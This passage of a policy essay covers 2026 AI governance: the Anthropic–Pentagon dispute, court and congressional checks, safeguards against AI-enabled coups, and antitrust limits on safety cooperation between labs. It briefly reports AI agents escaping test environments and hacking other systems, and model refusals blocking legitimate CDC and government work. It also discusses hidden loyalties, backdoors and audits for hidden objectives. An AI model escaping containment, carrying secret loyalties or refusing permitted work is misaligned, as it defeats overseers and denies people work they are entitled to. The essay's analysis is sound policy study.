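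Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

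Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

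Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, wrote that the two sides were "very close". In April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked the first label and the wider bans. On 27 August, she ruled against the government on almost every claim.

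Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage a system or maliciously insert an unwanted function. The government had no evidence that Anthropic would do either, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The law also did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

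The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more deferential and on 8 April refused to suspend the second label while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in military technology during an active conflict. At a May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the label "a spectacular overreach", while two other judges worried about how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

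Those two judges were the majority that upheld the label on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that they found the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. They thought the president and the secretary should decide how to balance the risks. Henderson dissented.

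On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November.

The courts therefore provided only a partial check. Lin's rulings protected Anthropic's business with companies that also sell to the military, which was probably worth far more to it than the Pentagon contract, but they did not make the Pentagon buy Claude. Michael had said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. The second label rested on another law, so Michael could still say after losing in California that Anthropic was a designated risk, as Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic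 remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* recounts.

### What Congress did

Congress could settle the underlying question by deciding which military uses of AI are lawful. Its main means of doing so is the National Defense Authorization Act, which it passes almost every year. The act for 2026, which predates the dispute, requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives its usual review of an autonomous weapon (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The department must also develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and apply it to all major systems by January 2028.

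A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few users. Forethought thinks such exclusive access would make a coup easier, so the threshold could exempt the systems that most need watching.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next act that would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down. It would also forbid the military from using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and that its protections against surveillance of Americans are less specific than those in rival bills. The draft relies on the Pentagon's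 testing office to check that the weapons work properly, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in the autumn would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Congress would learn more about what the military buys, but the reports would leave open whether the military may use AI for the two purposes Anthropic refused.

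### Who was checking whom

Anthropic's supporters can describe its refusal as a check on the state. It declined to help with something it thought dangerous to democracy, as Forethought hopes officials and soldiers would. The government responded with penalties that a judge found unlawful. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for how AI could concentrate power. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did retired senior military officers.

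The government saw the restrictions as a private company exercising power over the state. Voters chose the president, who appointed Hegseth, but nobody outside Anthropic elected Amodei or could appeal against its decision. People who approve of Anthropic's two restrictions may not approve of another company's. If one supplier can forbid surveillance it considers undemocratic, another can forbid military aid to an ally its owner dislikes.

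Refusing to sell something is normally much weaker than a veto. Anthropic's offer to help the department change suppliers is good evidence that it was not trying to control military decisions. The strongest evidence to the contrary is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders stated that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. That would have given Anthropic a say in particular operations.

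A company's refusal carries more power the further the company is ahead of its competitors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so the refusal delayed and inconvenienced the military but probably did not reduce its capability much. If Claude had been a year ahead of every alternative, Anthropic could have come close to having a veto, and the government would have had a much stronger motive to take control of the company. Competition limited Anthropic's power over the state, so its refusal gave the public little protection.

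### OpenAI's nonprofit

A board of directors is supposed to restrain a company's chief executive. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was set to return and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were set to leave. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not run the company without its staff. If AI systems had been doing most of the work, the outcome would have depended on whose instructions those systems followed.

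In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It kept the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop a model's release. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring along with California's, announced that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

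These powers are substantial on paper, but when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's share price. The attorneys general are a more independent check than the foundation because they can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but it did so after its own safety tests, so the decision is little evidence of whether the foundation would overrule a determined chief executive.

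Anthropic has a comparable arrangement, in which a trust whose members hold no shares can elect most of the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Neither company's structure gives the public a vote.

### Regulators, lawsuits and elections

The European Commission has had much stronger powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A developer that expected to gain a decisive lead might accept such a fine, but losing its European customers would be harder to accept.

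On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's authority is weakest over models that developers have not yet released. The Act also exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes, so although it can restrain an American company that sells to Europeans, it cannot restrain a European government that uses AI to entrench itself through its security services.

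Private lawsuits don't depend on a regulator's willingness to act. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

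So far the suit shows only that outsiders can bring such a claim. A judge may doubt that a law on unfair business practices was meant for deciding whether a whole field of research continues. Even an unsuccessful case could be useful if it got far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal documents. A victory would bind the five defendants but not foreign developers or the US military.

The result was clearer in elections, where the AI industry's money did not win it a friendly Congress. Its best-known campaign group, Leading the Future, had started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that the industry's groups did poorly in that month's midterms, while groups favouring AI safety did well.

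This is good evidence that voters can still defeat rich companies, but weak evidence that AI was their reason. Democrats won by wide margins nationally, and Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Some winners were also not independent of the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Companies can also influence legislation after an election through lobbying, which attracts less attention.

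### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

All these checks were designed for other purposes. Forethought proposes safeguards specifically to stop a small group from seizing power with AI. It argues that even safeguards a leader could remove might prevent that leader from ever getting a clear opportunity to seize power.

| Safeguard | Whom it mainly constrains | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Models that refuse to help seize power | Everyone who uses the model, including executives and officials | The developer, or a government that can compel it |
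| Audits for hidden loyalties | Developers' executives and staff | The developer if audits are voluntary, otherwise legislators |
| Security that binds executives | Developers' executives | The executives, unless someone else controls the system |
| Sharing capability with legislatures and auditors | Executives and heads of government | The developer, or a government that restricts access |
| Several suppliers for military systems | Each supplier | The defence ministry or head of government |
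| Transparency and whistleblower protection | Developers, and officials if the law covers them | Legislators, or officials who classify the information |

Requiring models to obey the law is not enough. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. The chief executive then asks it to give the next model a secret loyalty, which may not be illegal. Forethought therefore wants AI systems that do research to refuse specifically to give models secret loyalties, and wants several independent groups to test whether models follow such rules.

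Anthropic has adopted a broad version of this safeguard in Claude's constitution. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, rules out mass surveillance and uses that erode participation in civic life. Both companies wrote their own rules and can rewrite them. Someone who obtained a model's parameters could also retrain it to stop refusing.

Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners addressed the problem. The D.C. Circuit's majority later noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A government may therefore see this safeguard as a defect or even a security risk.

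**Audits.** An auditor looking for secret loyalties would examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. This suggests that audits can work if the developer opens its systems, but a chief executive with better AI than the auditors could probably hide a loyalty better than the researchers hid this aim.

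Anthropic has run such exercises on its own models, but this is only a partial adoption because Forethought is concerned that the developer's own leaders might be the culprits. Anthropic has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would be more independent if they could inspect training as well as safety practices.

The Pentagon raised a similar worry in Michael's memorandum justifying the label, which warned of hidden biases and backdoors in Claude. Lin noted that the department and its cloud suppliers test every Claude model before it enters service, and that the government had not explained why those tests were inadequate. If they are inadequate, the department should worry about all its AI suppliers, since it conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others. Better audits would reassure a government that distrusts an AI company, as well as citizens who distrust both the company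 and the government.

Ordinary security keeps outsiders from stealing a model. Forethought also wants security to stop senior executives from secretly altering a model or using a version without safeguards. A company could require two people from different departments to approve such access, and could send a record of each request to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. If the chief executive can replace both approvers and delete the record, these controls protect only against junior staff.

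Developers have taken the first part of this idea further than the second. The security standard Anthropic introduced in May 2025 included approval by a second person for access to model parameters, but Anthropic did not claim it would stop sophisticated insiders. No leading developer is publicly known to have a system that its chief executive could not override.

If legislators and auditors have AI systems as good as the executive's, they can use them to check official claims, find loopholes in proposed emergency laws or detect an attempted coup. But Anthropic shared a powerful model through Project Glasswing only with partners it chose, and no frontier developer has promised legislatures the same access its own leaders have.

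Legislators' access to AI can also depend on the executive branch they are supposed to oversee. In August 2025 Anthropic and the executive branch's General Services Administration (GSA) announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude six months later, the GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. A legislature that gets its AI through the executive could lose it in a dispute it had no part in. Congress could avoid this by buying its own access and hiring people who know how to use it.

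If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, a secret loyalty inserted by one company would affect only a third of them. This reduces the risk of a coup but doesn't eliminate it, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. And if all three companies train their robots to obey the president, having three suppliers does nothing to restrain the president.

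The US government already buys AI from several developers. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to review their purchasing rules within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. Having several vendors makes the military less dependent on any one company, but it also makes each company's refusal easier to ignore. Forethought would also limit the state so that no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The Senate committee's draft focuses on human control of each weapon, which would not stop one person from controlling them all.

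Forethought wants developers to be transparent about what their models can do, how the models should behave and what the companies use their computing power for. A 2025 California law makes some of this compulsory. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Congress could override the law with a weaker national standard.

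Congress's oversight of the military depends on what the Pentagon reports and what officials are willing to reveal. Whistleblower protection helps only while people inside the organisation know what is happening. If AI systems replaced most of a company's researchers or a ministry's staff, there would be fewer possible whistleblowers, so oversight would have to rely more on automatic records.

### Limiting companies without strengthening governments

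A safeguard that takes power from one organisation often gives it to another. Suppose a law requires developers to show every new model to a government agency three months before release. This makes it harder for a company to build a dangerous system in secret, but it also gives the government three months to study, and perhaps use, capabilities that nobody else outside the company has. If the law instead lets developers choose which government requests to refuse, an official who wants to spy on opponents will find it harder to do so, but a few executives will gain influence over public policy.

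Technical enforcement makes the conflict worse. Forethought lists technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that a leader couldn't remove alone. Anthropic's limits on the military were not technically enforced, which helped it in court. Lin could dismiss the government's fear of sabotage partly because Anthropic had no way to see, change or switch off a model once the military had it. If Anthropic had been able to block autonomous attacks remotely, it could have enforced its terms, but the department would have had a serious reason to treat the company as a risk, because Anthropic could have disabled its weapons.

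*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes designing AI policy as a system of checks and balances among people, the state, companies and AI systems themselves, with authority spread over several centres, much as in a federal constitution. This framework is useful for seeing who gains power from a new rule. Counting AI systems as a separate actor is less helpful for the problem of coups, where the worry is that a system has no independence from the person it serves. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy with working institutions, and an aspiring ruler would try to weaken those institutions first.

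Some measures avoid much of the trade-off by giving the new power to neither side. An audit could go to the president, a court and both parties in the legislature. Changing who can command a military system could require approval from officials who answer to different institutions. Such arrangements are slower, and in a war a government will have good reasons to want exceptions. The D.C. Circuit's decision in April shows that judges may grant them readily.

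Limits on government are better set by statute than by suppliers. A ban on mass surveillance with AI would have bound the Pentagon whichever company it used, and elected representatives would have chosen its wording. Hegseth asked only for lawful uses, so such a ban would have settled half the dispute in Anthropic's favour without giving the company authority over the military. Democrats could try to pass one in the new Congress, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

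## Whether cooperation on standards strengthens the largest developers

In 2026 several frontier developers wanted to coordinate on safety without waiting for Congress to pass a law, which can take years. Antitrust lawyers warned that some of this coordination might be illegal, and critics of the companies warned that legalising it would help the largest developers keep others out of the market. Both groups fear that competitors who meet to discuss safety will end up protecting one another's profits.

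### How US law treats agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model has made no agreement, so it does not break this rule.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they don't examine the effects or the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same thing.

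Five developers might adopt the same test for dangerous capabilities, and a small rival might show that customers now insist on this test, which the rival cannot afford. The five could reply that the test lets customers compare models. If the rival then proved that a much cheaper test would serve customers equally well, it would probably win its case.

Losing an antitrust suit is expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If an illegal agreement cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, they would lose $240 million and could recover $720 million.

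### From shared warnings to a shared pause

The fullest recent analysis of how these rules apply to AI safety is *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), by Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk. It lists ways developers could cooperate, from reporting near misses to pausing development together. These forms of cooperation restrict competition to very different degrees.

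| Kind of cooperation | What developers agree to do | Likely treatment in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Warn one another about attacks and flaws | Rule of reason, with little risk if they keep prices and plans to themselves |
| Common test methods | Measure dangerous capabilities in the same way | Rule of reason, with more risk if the test shuts out rivals |
| Shared release thresholds | Hold back any model that fails an agreed test | Uncertain, depending on how free each developer remains |
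| Agreed limits on pace | Develop or release models more slowly | Serious risk of being illegal per se |

A warning that certain accounts are copying a model's answers helps other developers defend themselves and has little effect on competition. A release date is more sensitive, because if Google knew Anthropic's next model was six months away, it would have less reason to hurry or cut its prices.

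A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says the law might also cover some AI safety research but recommends that Congress say so explicitly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs an industry safety group, the Frontier Model Forum. He said that its members had discussed how to identify distillation by Chinese companies but, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it.

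Common test methods can increase competition by giving customers a reliable way to compare products. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared that regulators would object to anything more. Testing an unreleased model would reveal a competitor's plans, but it would also find problems before the public encountered them.

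Release thresholds restrict competition more directly because they can keep a product off the market. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models while researchers investigate. All of them resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

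The legal risk of this scheme depends on how firmly it binds the developers. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there may be no agreement for a court to strike down. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the arrangement is riskier but still defensible. If the developers promise one another to pause, a court could treat the promise as an agreement to limit output and find it illegal per se.

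A pause that developers could abandon at any time would do little to reassure their rivals. A credible pause would need firm commitments, a way to check compliance and penalties for breaking the agreement. But Felstead points out that these same features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement existed.

Even OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was about to build AGI could create a competition problem. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it also promised to assist the other project. That project would presumably need to consent, and the two could then have an agreement that removed a competitor. Felstead doubts that this will happen, because the promise has no measurable trigger.

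### Why safety is a difficult defence

The main obstacle is a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work, which might cause bridges or buildings to fail. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, so companies could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

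The engineers' argument closely resembles the one for pacing, which is that rivalry tempts developers to skimp on safety. A court that followed the 1978 decision might accept that the danger was real and still reject the defence. It might say that Congress should deal with the danger.

Developers have a better defence if their agreement improves competition as well as safety. Customers may be reluctant to buy an AI agent if they can't tell whether it will leak their data, and a common test could help a careful developer win their business. This defence works for shared tests and perhaps for some release thresholds, but hardly for a general slowdown, which only makes customers wait longer for better products.

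Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. Few companies would want to test this in court, because winning could take years and a friendly administration could not protect them from lawsuits by private parties or state attorneys general.

A statute would largely remove the problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, they would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Democrats' midterm victory has since improved its chances.

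### European competition law

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, published the first full analysis of how competition law applies to cooperation between AI companies, concentrating on the European Union. EU law applies to American and Chinese developers that have customers in Europe. It can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and private claims can add to the bill. Hua and Belfield mention a British claim for £14 billion against Mastercard, which followed a European decision that had imposed no fine at all. (Mastercard later settled it for £200 million.)

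Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, much as Section 1 of the Sherman Act does in the United States. However, Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in the market. A common safety test could plausibly meet all four conditions. A pause by every leading developer would have particular trouble meeting the last, because none of them would still be competing to build better models.

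Hua and Belfield examine 14 kinds of cooperation, including OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, pledges to share extraordinary profits, information exchanges and common standards. They conclude that companies can avoid serious legal problems if they structure the cooperation carefully. They are more optimistic than Felstead is about a pause in the United States, partly because most of the cooperation they consider is much milder than a pause. They deliberately leave aside whether competition law makes AI safer overall, so their analysis doesn't address whether the public should want companies to cooperate.

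### Guidance and the Banks-Schiff bill

In December 2024, the US Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines for companies on collaborating with competitors, saying they were outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who soon became the FTC's chairman, objected. The guidelines would have given the leading developers only limited assurance, because their general "safety zone" covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together have more than 84% of the market for AI agents.

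On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on whether to issue new guidelines. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, called the inquiry timely and was one of several organisations that asked for guidance on AI security. The agencies had not issued any by August.

The antitrust agencies can issue guidance on how they will act, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption for such sharing the following year.

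The Banks-Schiff bill would do something similar for AI. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 23 July, and nine House members from both parties sponsored a version there. The bill covers six kinds of risk, including distillation by China or another hostile state, help with biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. Developers could share information about these risks. They could also agree to delay the development or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

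The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action had another purpose. Developers that agreed to pause both because of a dangerous capability and to save money might lose their protection. This condition makes the exemption hard to abuse, but it could also mean that the exemption does little to reassure cautious company lawyers.

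Other parts of the bill favour the companies, which must notify the Justice Department but do not need its approval. The notice is confidential, so smaller rivals might never learn that the leaders had agreed to hold back a model. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. If the companies prove their purpose, the Attorney General can still ask a court to stop them, but must show that their agreement would probably increase the AI security risks the bill covers, which do not include capability concentration.

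A Just Security article argues that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but it was written by people who advised the bill's sponsors. An automatic end date and a public notice with security details removed would make the exemption easier to trust.

Progress has been slow. The House bill was still with the Judiciary Committee in August, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2026). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

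The Trump administration wants American companies to coordinate against distillation but is hostile to broader coordination. In October, it accused AI companies of "moat-digging" after they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

### Buist v. Anthropic

While Congress considered an exemption, four subscribers to AI services asked a court to rule that the leading developers had already broken the law. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in San Francisco on 18 September, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown. They accuse the four companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would make a paid subscription less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent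 other subscribers nationwide.

The case relies almost entirely on what executives said in public. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

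Lehane's statement is the most useful to the plaintiffs because it describes contact between competitors. But companies can talk for weeks without agreeing to anything, and chief executives who praise the same essay may have decided independently that it was right. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement slowed the companies down. Anthropic delayed training a model, but it could argue that it did so alone, for security and safety reasons.

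The plaintiffs do not dispute that the safety concerns are sincere, and after the engineers' case they have little need to. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation. US courts have long protected joint lobbying by competitors, even for a law that would hurt their rivals.

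The case had reached only the complaint stage in September. It could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because the complaint cites Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Other companies may conclude it is safer not to discuss the law in public.

### What antitrust experts prefer

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts whether developers should have special protection when they agree to slow the release of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Several suggested that the agencies answer companies' questions about specific plans, which they can already do through letters and advisory opinions. Just Security objects that these replies often take months.

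Experts who opposed an exemption argued that Congress might write one that technology soon made obsolete, and that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. One expert preferred regulation in advance because the major developers had shown that they would not make AI safe on their own. Another wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, fearing that companies would otherwise gradually stretch the rules.

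The participants disagreed about what existing law allows. Some thought the rule of reason could deal with legitimate safety cooperation, but one thought *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* might prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all. If that is correct, guidance would help developers share information and tests, but a coordinated pause would remain very risky. The Chamber chose the participants, so their answers are a better guide to the arguments than to opinion across the profession.

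### How common rules can protect incumbents

A rule can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. Suppose every developer must spend $20 million a year on audits, security and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales but 40% for one with $50 million. The large company might even profit from the rule. If the cost kept out a rival that would have taken 1% of its sales, it would spend $20 million and keep $200 million in revenue.

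This effect is smaller at the frontier, where every competitor needs a lot of money anyway. Training a model with 10^26 operations might cost roughly $140 million, so $20 million in compliance would add about 14%, or less if the total included staff and experiments. The burden would be much worse for a company that adapted an existing model for dentists, so a rule written for frontier developers could do the most damage if it covered everyone.

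What a rule requires can matter more than the cost of complying. If a standard required developers to monitor users and withdraw a model after release, a company that published its model's parameters could not comply however much it spent. Hallas (2026) reports in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics see the safety campaign as designed to sideline American companies that favour more open models. A standard can also match what one company already does. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic has already introduced, so its rivals would bear most of the new costs.

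Cooperation against distillation would help the leading developers most directly. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. If the leading developers all limited their best new models to trusted partners for a few months, Chinese companies would find it harder to copy them. American start-ups outside the trusted group would also have to wait for access. A developer normally loses customers when it holds back a good model, but it would not if the other leading developers did the same.

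Limits on pace could widen or narrow a lead, depending on their design. If the leader is 12 months ahead and everyone pauses for six months, it is still 12 months ahead. If everyone agrees to stop at the leader's present level, the followers can catch up in about a year. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability are closer to the second design. But a limit that applied only to released models would let the leader keep improving its internal ones, and outsiders might think the gap was closing when it was actually growing.

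### Doubts about self-regulation

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks until Washington has better leadership. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout sees the request as part of a wider pattern, since the companies have also asked for a regulator that deals only with AI and for federal law to override state laws. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues from the right that nobody needs to capture these regulations because they came from big business in the first place.

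Some evidence counts against the view that safety is only a pretext. Amodei has asked for binding law as well as an exemption, and Anthropic's training delay gave its competitors at least six weeks. A company that wanted only to keep its lead would probably not have given them that time. But sincere executives can still prefer rules that suit their companies, and a future executive could use an exemption for worse purposes. Congress should therefore judge an exemption by what it permits, whatever its supporters intend.

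Karpf's doubts about voluntary monitoring would apply even if every executive were sincere. Evaluators working inside a developer would analyse the same data as its employees and need the same skills. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Many evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earned a fifth of what its employees did, but if they were paid the same, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company's success.

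Karpf compares this arrangement to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. A levy on all frontier developers could pay evaluators without letting any one company choose them. A regulator could impose fines when the evaluators found violations, but both measures would require a law.

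### Sparing small developers

Exempting small companies is the simplest reply to the argument about compliance costs. California's 2025 law applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At that threshold, the $20 million in the earlier example would be 4% of revenue, and a company with $50 million in revenue would not have to pay it.

But a small company can build a dangerous model. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing yet to sell would escape California's heaviest duties because it has no revenue. Thresholds based on computing would cover fewer of the models that matter as training becomes more efficient. California counts a company as a frontier developer if it uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer.

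A threshold based on capability would match the danger more closely. Every developer could run a short, cheap test, and only those whose models showed dangerous abilities would face a full audit. Governments could also pay for the audits, which would remove much of the advantage that larger developers have. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading developers' models at public expense.

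Small developers would face costs without shared rules too. Legal uncertainty is a fixed cost, and Just Security notes that start-ups have fewer resources for long legal reviews. States with different safety laws could each require their own paperwork. Customers who cannot reliably judge safety may buy from a famous company, whereas a respected certificate would let an unknown developer show that its model is equally safe.

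The public could suffer greater harm if developers were barred from agreeing on release thresholds and no law set any, because each would have to decide how much testing it could do without falling behind its rivals. A slightly more concentrated market might be acceptable if it prevented a major accident, but not if the same law could prevent the accident and exempt companies whose models posed little danger.

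### Who should set the standards

Whoever writes a safety standard gains some control over which models reach the market.

| Who sets the standard | Who gains power | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The companies that take part, especially the leaders | Rules that suit their own products |
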